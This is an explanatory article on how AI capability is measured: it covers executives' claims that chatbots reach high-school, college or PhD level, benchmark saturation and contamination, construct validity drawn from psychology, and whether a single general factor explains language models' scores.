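# Measuring the general capability of AI systems on everyday tasks, and whether school, college and PhD levels are valid measures

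## AI described as a high-school student, a graduate or a PhD

An educational-level comparison is a claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs like a person at a given stage of schooling, such as a high-school student, a university graduate or someone with a PhD. Companies make these claims when they launch new systems, and newspapers report them to a public that has few other ways to judge how capable AI has become. Most of the claims are about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in text (and now images) and write text in reply.

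In a June 2024 interview at Dartmouth's engineering school, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, compared the company's models to people of different ages and levels of schooling. Murati said GPT-3, released in 2020, had "maybe toddler-level intelligence", as quoted by Digital Trends, and GPT-4, released in 2023, was more like a smart high-schooler. Murati expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" within a couple of years. The school's own account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), includes that qualifier in its opening lines. When the interviewer pressed for a date, Murati answered "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

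When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the company's models to people at different levels of education. He told reporters at a briefing that GPT-3 had "sort of felt to me like talking to a high school student", GPT-4 had felt like a college student, and GPT-5 felt like a PhD-level expert (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a stronger version from the launch itself, "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything". A month earlier, Elon Musk had called Grok, a competing chatbot, "better than PhD level in everything".

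Murati and Altman assigned the same OpenAI models different education levels. Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a high-school student, while Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student. Neither tied the levels to a test in these remarks, and Altman described an impression from conversation. Murati's forecast of PhD-level ability, due around the end of 2025, covered specific tasks, while Altman's claim covered anything at all. This difference matters when judging her forecast, because a model can reach PhD level on some tasks and still fall far short of the broader claim.

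Laboratories were still using the scale in 2026. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview released that February, the chief executive of Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models had gone from smart high-school student to smart college student and were now "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", and were already further along in coding. Amodei added that the frontier was "a little bit uneven". By September OpenAI had changed its vocabulary and presented its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, though laboratories disagree about the definition.

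### Why people reach for the school scale

Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI suggested to the BBC that the GPT-5 launch might be "mostly marketing". Some of it surely is, but the comparison would not have spread so far if it served no purpose. OpenAI has also used it privately. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI executives showed employees a scale whose second level is a system that solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.

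The scale is attractive because everybody has been through at least part of it. A reader who has never used a chatbot knows roughly what separates a high-school essay from a doctoral thesis. AI has no agreed unit of capability. Engineers can count a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or the computing operations used to train it, but those figures measure size and cost. Test scores come closer to measuring ability but are hard to combine. On the day of its release, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, 74.9% on a set of software repairs and 46.2% on a hard set of health questions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). These scores don't show that the model was half as good at medicine as at mathematics, because each percentage applies only to its own test.

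"PhD-level" reduces such a table of scores to one label. In the same launch announcement, OpenAI uses the phrase "PhD‑level intelligence" away from the scores, in a passage about conversational tone that compares the model to a helpful friend.

The school scale is convenient, but it assumes that reaching a late stage means having mastered the earlier ones. This is almost always true of people, so we can infer that someone with a doctorate in physics can also count and do fractions. Whether anything similar is true of language models is an open empirical question. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), a commentary from the University of Sydney, calls the use of human ability tests on AI "fundamentally misleading".

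### How a language model comes to have a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters start with random values. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as contest problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result.

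Training an AI model does not resemble progressing from first grade to graduate school. Amodei told Patel that no human sees trillions of words, and placed pre-training somewhere between human learning and the evolution of the brain. Simple material does not have to come before hard material, and the developer holds no year-end exams.

To answer a question, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is random, the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before giving a final answer, and developers can set how much reasoning they do.

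A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A script sends every item to the model under the same instructions, and researchers score the outputs and report the share of items the model got right. Multiple-choice answers must match the correct letter, answers to mathematics contests must match the correct final number, and code must pass automated tests. Essays, advice and other open answers need a judge, often a second language model, and the judge can be wrong. OpenAI reported in a footnote to its GPT-5 results that one benchmark's standard automatic grader frequently mis-scored responses and that a stronger grader did noticeably better.

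The conditions of a test matter about as much as its questions. OpenAI ran its evaluations at a high setting for reasoning effort, which in ChatGPT represents "the upper bound of what a user might experience". It also warned against directly comparing contest scores achieved with tools, such as a code interpreter, to scores achieved without them. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from quite different conditions.

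A test score should be compared with the chance score, which is what blind guessing would earn. The chance score is 25% on a test with four options per item, and 0.1% on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If s is the observed score and c the chance score, both as fractions, then (s − c) / (1 − c) is the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score that the model has covered. A score of 30% covers less than 7% of that distance on a four-option test, which is little better than guessing, but almost 30% of it on AIME.

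Benchmark scores are also subject to sampling error. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the 477 items of the software benchmark in its announcement. The standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.02, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 79%. A score of 77% would not by itself be clear evidence that a rival model was better.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn its way around unfamiliar environments and reason abstractly. *OpenAI发布地球最强大模型GPT-6* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), gave scores on it of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Even a much better model could add only 0.1 percentage points to that. Near the top of the scale, the few remaining errors may also be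 mistakes in the answer key rather than the model's.

Benchmark designers respond by writing harder tests. A well-known one is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from dozens of subjects. Its designers set out to make it extremely difficult for AI models, as Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* explained, and accepted only questions that were precise, unambiguous, solvable and not answerable by a simple web search. A score of 40% on such a test does not mean "fail" as it would on a school report, because the questions target whatever the models of the day get wrong rather than what pupils of a certain age should know.

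Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where benchmark questions, past exam papers and worked solutions are widely available. A model trained on a test item may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. The score then overstates how well the model would do on new items, and outsiders who cannot inspect the training data have trouble telling by how much. To reduce this risk, designers write new items and keep some unpublished. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote new prompts for a benchmark of elementary tasks that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. They published only about a fifth of the prompts.

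### What "PhD-level" can mean

Describing a model by a level of education can mean three different things, even when the score behind the description is clean, well above chance and from a benchmark with room left at the top. It can mean that the model passes exams set at that level, that it scores about as well as people with that qualification on the same questions, or that it can do what those people can do.

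Showing that a model passes an exam requires only the exam and a pass mark, and whoever sets the exam chooses both. Showing that it scores like doctorate holders requires a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Showing that it can do what doctorate holders do requires evidence beyond the exam. Doctoral students spend years finding a question, failing at it, and producing new knowledge, and an exam with known answers tests little of that. This gap is rarely a concern with people, because they take the exam alongside years of study. For a model, someone has to show that the ability comes with the score, which is the problem of construct validity.

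Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, shows how far apart these claims can lie. The model "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning", according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which cited 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. By any ordinary pass mark the GPQA result is a pass. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, human experts get around 90% in their own fields, by the figure that Live Science gave, so there the model fell far short of matching them. (The comparison is unkind to the model in one respect: each expert answers for a single field while the model sits the whole exam, and one expert who attempted every subject would very likely do worse than 37.5%.)

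Two months before the launch, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said of current models, "They're not PhD intelligences". According to Analytics India Magazine, he told interviewers that the models had some capabilities at that level but were not capable in general, and could still make mistakes in high-school mathematics or simple counting if a question was put in a certain way. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again said that AI had not reached general intelligence, as NDTV reported in *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. His remarks don't contradict Google's scores, which support the claim about passing a hard exam. But the phrase "PhD-level" encourages readers to think that models can do what doctorate holders do.

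Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, have since become much more capable than Gemini 3, and most people with doctorates could not do some of the work they now do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Yet Kelly and colleagues found that models from several companies could not count the steamless coffee mugs at the front of a picture, or list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt at the study's elementary tasks, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models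 tested, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

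## When a test score supports a claim about ability

A benchmark score is a count of right answers. The claim that a model can reason goes further, because reasoning is an ability that nobody can observe directly and that applies to many questions no one has asked yet. Psychologists call such an ability a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of that construct.

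The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what to investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained why the committee needed it. An employer who tests applicants on handling blocks can compare the scores with how well the same people later do the job. A psychologist who tests for anxiety has no such outcome to check against, and a psychiatrist's rating may be no better a measure than the test itself. Tests of reasoning and understanding have the same problem, whether the test-taker is a person or a language model.

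### Kinds of evidence

Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds, each with its own name. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes these names from psychology and applies them to benchmarks for language models.

A test has face validity if it looks, at first sight, like it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a set of stories with questions about what each character believes looks like a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. But whether a test has face validity is only weak evidence of what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a column of mercury does not look like a measure of how hot things feel, yet it gave more regular results than touch and replaced it.

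Content validity means that a test's items cover all the important parts of the construct. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of a skewed sample, because a model's score on such problems would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers, which language models of the time had trouble with.

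Convergent validity means the score agrees with other measures of the same or a closely related thing. Suppose two teams independently build benchmarks for continuing sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Models that do well on one should do well on the other, and if they don't, at least one benchmark measures something else. Some writers call agreement between two tests of the same thing concurrent validity. Discriminant validity means the score does not correlate with measures of things that are supposed to be distinct from the construct. If scores on a reasoning test rose and fell with scores on a test of emotional intelligence, both tests might instead be measuring how well a model follows instructions.

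A test score has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome somebody cares about. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes a person who uses reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms. That person needs evidence that models with higher scores fill in tax forms better.

### Two ways for a test to fail

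A test can leave out part of the construct, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. A reasoning benchmark made only of number sequences would have this problem, because reasoning also includes drawing conclusions from premises and planning several steps ahead. Test scores can also depend on something other than the construct, which psychologists call construct-irrelevant variance. In a mathematics exam with long and difficult wording, some of the differences in pupils' scores come from differences in reading ability.

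Factors unrelated to the ability being tested can raise or lower a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which other programs can read. A model may solve the problem but get no credit because it misplaced a bracket. Contamination, by contrast, inflates the score.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers. If most errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the question, a low score doesn't show that someone is weak at mathematics. They also cited an analysis of a data interpretation test, which found that scores depended strongly on a pupil's tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was about.

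Researchers have measured two distortions of this kind in well-known AI benchmarks. One is wrong answer keys. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that the official answers to about 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points) conflicted with peer-reviewed literature, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so if the rate holds across those subjects, roughly 5% of all its questions have doubtful official answers. Developers kept citing the exam, and more than 60% of its mentions in the 2025 release announcements that Baack and colleagues studied came after FutureHouse published its review.

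The other distortion is contamination. Researchers can estimate it by writing new items of the same kind and seeing how far scores fall, but a fall can have other causes. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss the best-known case, a second version of ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. The gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models, which would not be expected if the cause were years of tuning models to the old test set. The researchers who rebuilt the test set attributed the gap to subtle differences in how they had collected the images.

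Training for a test does not always make the test invalid. Cronbach and Meehl, drawing on the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, argued that a test is still a valid measure of thinking if coaching improves a pupil's thinking as well as the score, but a poor one if coaching improves only the score. A developer who trains a model on thousands of contest problems may have raised its mathematical ability, its contest technique or both. Testing the model on problems from outside the contest would show which.

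### What makes an interpretation valid

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe, which they called a nomological network. Their example is an imaginary test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Only the anxiety interpretation fits all these results.

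The method can also give rough limits on how much of a score the construct explains. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then, leaving random error aside, at least 0.40² = 16% of the variation in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity, so creativity can explain at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit on the share creativity explains is 0.60² = 36%.

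AI researchers are being asked to meet a standard for validating tests that psychologists developed but often don't meet themselves. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A score on an arithmetic test might support the claim that a pupil has learned the syllabus but not the claim that the pupil will do well in physics, so calling the test valid makes sense only if we say what it is valid for. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1994) called the old division into content, criterion and construct validity "fragmented and incomplete", partly because it ignored the social consequences of using scores.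 Kane turned the idea into a procedure in which the person making a claim states it exactly, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each one, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2004, arguing that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, even large correlations are not enough. A thermometer meets it because heat makes the mercury expand.

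Freiesleben argues that benchmarks of AI capability need the network account. The causal account requires proof that reasoning exists inside a model and produces its answers. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but no mechanism for reasoning as a whole is as well established. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop speaking of measuring a model's reasoning for this reason, since words like "reasoning" help people predict what a model will do. Messick and Kane's approach avoids the question of whether reasoning exists inside the model, but in his view it gives little help in defining reasoning.

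Freiesleben's procedure therefore starts with the network and builds the tests afterwards. He takes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychology as a first draft of the network. It organises human abilities into narrow tasks, broad abilities made up of those tasks, and a general factor above them. To measure reasoning, one of the broad abilities, designers would build a benchmark for each of its tasks, check each benchmark, and combine the results into a weighted average. They would then check across many models whether the combined score correlates with measures of working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If so, either the benchmarks or the theory must change, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

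The theory describes people, so it may not apply to language models. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning in models may turn out to be related to different abilities. He starts from the human network because readers give "reasoning" its human meaning and expect a good reasoner to have the other abilities that usually come with it. This seems a sound reason, provided that researchers treat the network as a hypothesis. If the human pattern of correlations doesn't appear across models, researchers will have learned something about models, and will also have reason to be careful about using the word "reasoning" to describe them.

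The choice of account matters more for some claims than for others. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes can follow Kane and ask whether scores on sample notes predict good summaries on its own wards, without any theory of reasoning. A company that announces a model with "advanced reasoning" has named a construct, and anyone checking that claim by Kane's method would have to define "reasoning". Kane thought that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network, so the two approaches overlap more than their supporters' disputes suggest.

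### From an answer to a decision

Kane described the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing, lists the evidence that each link needs. In outline the chain runs as follows:

1. **From answers to a score.** The marks must capture what was right and wrong in the answers. This takes clear questions, a correct key and consistent marking.
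2. **From the score to the whole class of such tasks.** The items must be a large and fair enough sample that other items of the same kind would give much the same result.
3. **From that class of tasks to performance outside the test.** People or models that do well on the items must also do well in the real situations the claim is about.
4. **From performance to a decision.** Acting on the score must do more good than harm.

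Kane compared the links to the spans of a bridge: if one gives way, the others cannot carry the conclusion, however strong they are.

GSM8K is a good case to try this on because its subject is so modest. OpenAI researchers released this set of grade-school word problems in 2021, and frontier models have long since saturated it. A problem of this type might read, "A baker fills four trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. How many remain?" The scoring program checks only the final number. OpenAI presented the problems as useful for probing "informal reasoning", and researchers have often taken scores as evidence of mathematical reasoning.

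The link from answers to score is fairly reliable, since an answer such as 18 rolls is either right or wrong. Test conditions still matter. GSM8K's designers gave their own model a calculator, and without one the score depends more on arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 4 × 12 − 30, for the scoring program to calculate. The program also has to find the final number in a page of text. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that every stage of running a benchmark, starting with the wording of the instructions, can introduce bugs and involves choices that can change the score.

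The link from score to all such problems is a matter of statistics. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the error when model f answers question x and the key gives y, here 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The benchmark yields the average error on its n items,

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

while the claim is about the expected error R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on a new question from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating R̂ as an estimate of R: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so sampling error is small, about 1.2 percentage points either way for a score of 95%. Its designers also gave the people writing the problems varied starting points to avoid repetition. Independence from the model is the weak spot. When other researchers wrote a fresh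 set of similar problems, scores fell significantly, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination. Exams for people also rarely repeat a question in different words, and a model can solve one version and fail another.

The claim about mathematical reasoning depends on the link to performance outside the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this link in two. Extrapolation runs from one benchmark to other benchmarks, and researchers can check it by experiment. Conceptualisation runs from benchmarks to the ability itself, and depends largely on argument about what the ability includes. For GSM8K, extrapolation would mean that models with high scores also do well on other collections of school mathematics. Conceptualisation is harder to defend. GSM8K's designers traced the difficulty of the problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a single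 score does not separate the two. A word problem also supplies every number the solver needs, whereas a person planning a household budget has to decide which numbers matter and go and find them. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems and ask for more clarity wherever the interpretation stretches to "logical reasoning". (For a claim about doctoral ability this stretch is far longer.)

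Suppose a school wants to use a high-scoring model as a mathematics tutor. Even if the model reasons well, a tutor also has to spot where a child went wrong and choose what to explain next, and GSM8K tests neither skill. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, ask for a decision rule that serves its goal, treats different groups fairly and has no bad effects on the wider system. The school would have to look for such effects in its pupils, for instance by checking whether they still learn to do the problems themselves.

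### What 445 benchmarks report about their own validity

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers supply this kind of evidence. They began with 46,114 articles presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 specialists reviewed these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A reviewer coded each article on its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. For a random 46 articles, agreement between two reviews was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

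Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were for concepts that have many competing definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Designers often used whichever items were easiest to get, with 12.3% relying entirely on such convenience samples and another 27.0% relying on them in part. Only 16.0% of articles reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models, so most rankings came with no indication of whether they could be due to chance. About a third of articles (32.4%) compared models with a human baseline. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

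An article that offers no such evidence may still describe a good test, but readers can't tell whether it does. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some that appear prominently in product launches.

From these results the reviewers drew eight recommendations.

| Recommendation | What it asks designers to do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State precisely what the test covers and leaves out, and measure its parts separately |
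| Measure only the phenomenon | Check how far answer formats and unrelated skills affect the score |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample systematically from the possible tasks, and include variations that are known to trip models up |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what comes from older tests, and compare results on the old and new versions |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for it, and keep some items unpublished |
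| Use statistical methods | Report the sample size and the uncertainty of every main score |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from the construct or from something else |
| Justify construct validity | Give reasons for each step from definition to task to score |

### Benchmarks with general names

Some critics doubt that better design can make a test of general ability valid. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made this case in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). By their definition, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts, a community of researchers treats a benchmark as representing certain tasks or abilities. The community can decide badly what the data represent, and any dataset is a limited selection that particular people made for particular reasons. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's summary of the argument, benchmarks can faithfully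 capture only well-specified tasks.

An exam can be useful even though it tests only a sample of its subject. But the sample can represent the whole subject only if someone can say what the subject contains. A geometry teacher can list the topics in the course and take questions from each. No such list exists for "language understanding" or "general intelligence", so the designer of a benchmark for either one cannot show that its questions are a fair sample.

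A benchmark's name can mislead people about what it measures. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has pointed out that researchers name benchmarks after general abilities, such as reading comprehension or language understanding, and that the public then takes a record score as proof of the ability. For example, when a model beats people on one dataset of questions about short passages, the public may conclude that AI reads better than humans.

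Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. Announcements also labelled the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's designers describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI, which makes Grok, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

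They then examined five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, at least one of which appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. Much of the content was science. Mathematics accounts for 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test that Google cited for Gemini 3, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. All five benchmarks rely on a distinction between knowledge and reasoning that their designers never define. GPQA's designers wanted questions with answers that non-experts could not check, for experiments on how people might supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. They did not set out to rank models. Using the questions to measure scientific ability is legitimate, but on Messick and Kane's view it is a new interpretation that needs its own evidence.

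Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve mainly to support a story of progress. Their counts support part of this conclusion, since inconsistent labels and scattered choices of benchmarks make models hard to compare. But the counts don't show what the developers intended, and the study left out the longer technical documents in which developers often report more. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, and the others reviewed the result.

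### Whether flawed benchmarks still track progress

Despite these faults, benchmarks have been very useful. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the field's method as a simple trick of splitting the data in two, letting developers do anything they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the rest. It says benchmarks have driven progress despite long-standing complaints about narrow goals and gaming, but that they now face a crisis.

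ImageNet provides the best evidence for this defence. Scores fell on the rebuilt test set, but the models stayed in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka also report a study in which the ranking of 16 models on ImageNet carried over almost perfectly to other image-classification tasks. In another, six influential learning methods produced similar gains on a deliberately different collection of images. These results held even though about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label and only one counts as correct. Such errors affect every model to some degree, so they distort the scores more than the order.

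Language models' scores on hard mathematics benchmarks rose steeply, and models went on to help solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. If the scores had risen only because answers had leaked, the models would not have helped solve these problems, whose solutions nobody knew. Few school exams have such strong evidence of criterion validity, though this evidence is for mathematics rather than for reasoning in general.

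Sampling error can also change rankings. In a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, the winning model for school grades changed more than half the time when researchers drew repeated samples from the evaluation data. Stable rankings in image classification also don't guarantee stable rankings among chatbots, whose developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret.

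Even a perfectly stable ranking supports only a comparison between models. We can say that this year's model is better at mathematics than last year's only if the order holds on new problems. Saying that a model does mathematics like a graduate places it at a fixed point on a scale made for people, so the size of its score matters too. On ImageNet, new pictures changed the size of the scores rather than their order.

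## Whether general capability is one quantity

Saying that one model is generally better than another treats capability as a single quantity, like height. Analysts do this when they rank models by an overall score, and people do it when they place a model on the school scale, which has one set of levels for all subjects.

General capability is one quantity if a single number for each model is enough to predict its score on every benchmark, apart from random error. Two models with the same number would then do equally well on every benchmark, and a model with a higher number would never do worse on any. No collection of real models fits this pattern exactly, so the practical question is how much information the single number loses.

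A single number for general capability may or may not correspond to anything inside a model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between psychometric g and psychological g. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychological g is a supposed cause of that pattern, such as the speed or efficiency of a person's brain. Under several theories of intelligence, the pattern exists but psychological g does not.

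### How researchers find a general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on quite different mental tests were positively correlated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation in people at about 0.45 to 0.50 and looks for the same pattern in language models.

They used factor analysis, which treats each test score as partly the product of a hidden quantity that all the tests share. In its simplest form,

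xⱼ = lⱼf + eⱼ

where xⱼ is a test-taker's score on test j, f is the hidden factor, lⱼ (the loading) is how strongly that test depends on the factor, and eⱼ is everything specific to the test, including error. If every variable has the same spread, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variation that the factor explains, so 81% and 64% in this example. A computer program searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations at once. If a single factor with positive loadings on every test does most of the work, researchers call it a general factor.

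Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and their benchmark results. Many were near-copies, and removing these left 591. The 12 tests included choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, doing school arithmetic, and answering questions about medicine and passages on history. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.73. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people.

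Part of the difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less random error than a person's. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The tests were also fairly similar, and none involved spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only acquired knowledge and skill.

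The researchers had planned to find four narrower abilities below the general one: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. A statistical model with these four abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances, so they settled for the general factor plus one narrower factor that combined reading and knowledge.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a strong general factor in a different set of 156 models, with one factor explaining 75% of the variation in their scores on ten popular benchmarks. The researchers took this as strong evidence for a general capability, but also as a limitation of current testing, because many of the benchmarks seemed to measure the same construct.

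*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a 2023 study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, which found separate factors for language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, which they put down to the small sample.

### What a correlation between models can show

These correlations are calculated across models, so we can learn little from them about what happens inside any one model. Larger hospitals have more surgeons and more parking spaces, so the two numbers correlate, but no single "hospital ability" produces both. Language models likewise differ in size and amount of training, and both affect nearly everything a model does.

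Krakauer gives further reasons why the correlations are high. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models tend to be better at everything. Developers also train their models on overlapping web text and work to raise scores on benchmarks they know about. Scores in mathematics and reading could therefore rise together across models even if the two abilities had nothing in common inside a model.

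The release date is easy to check. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five benchmarks in a core set. The method was principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest possible variance. This sum, the first component, explained 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line, which shows whether a model was good or bad for its date. The average correlation was now 0.71, and the first component still explained 77%. (The two figures agree. If K tests all correlate at r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation, which is 77% for five tests at 0.71.)

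Kearns made a similar check for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. So neither date nor size alone accounts for the general factor. The remaining correlation could come from a shared ability or from the quality of the training data, which neither check controls for.

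The pattern may be weakening as developers specialise. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when models that write out long reasoning arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this.

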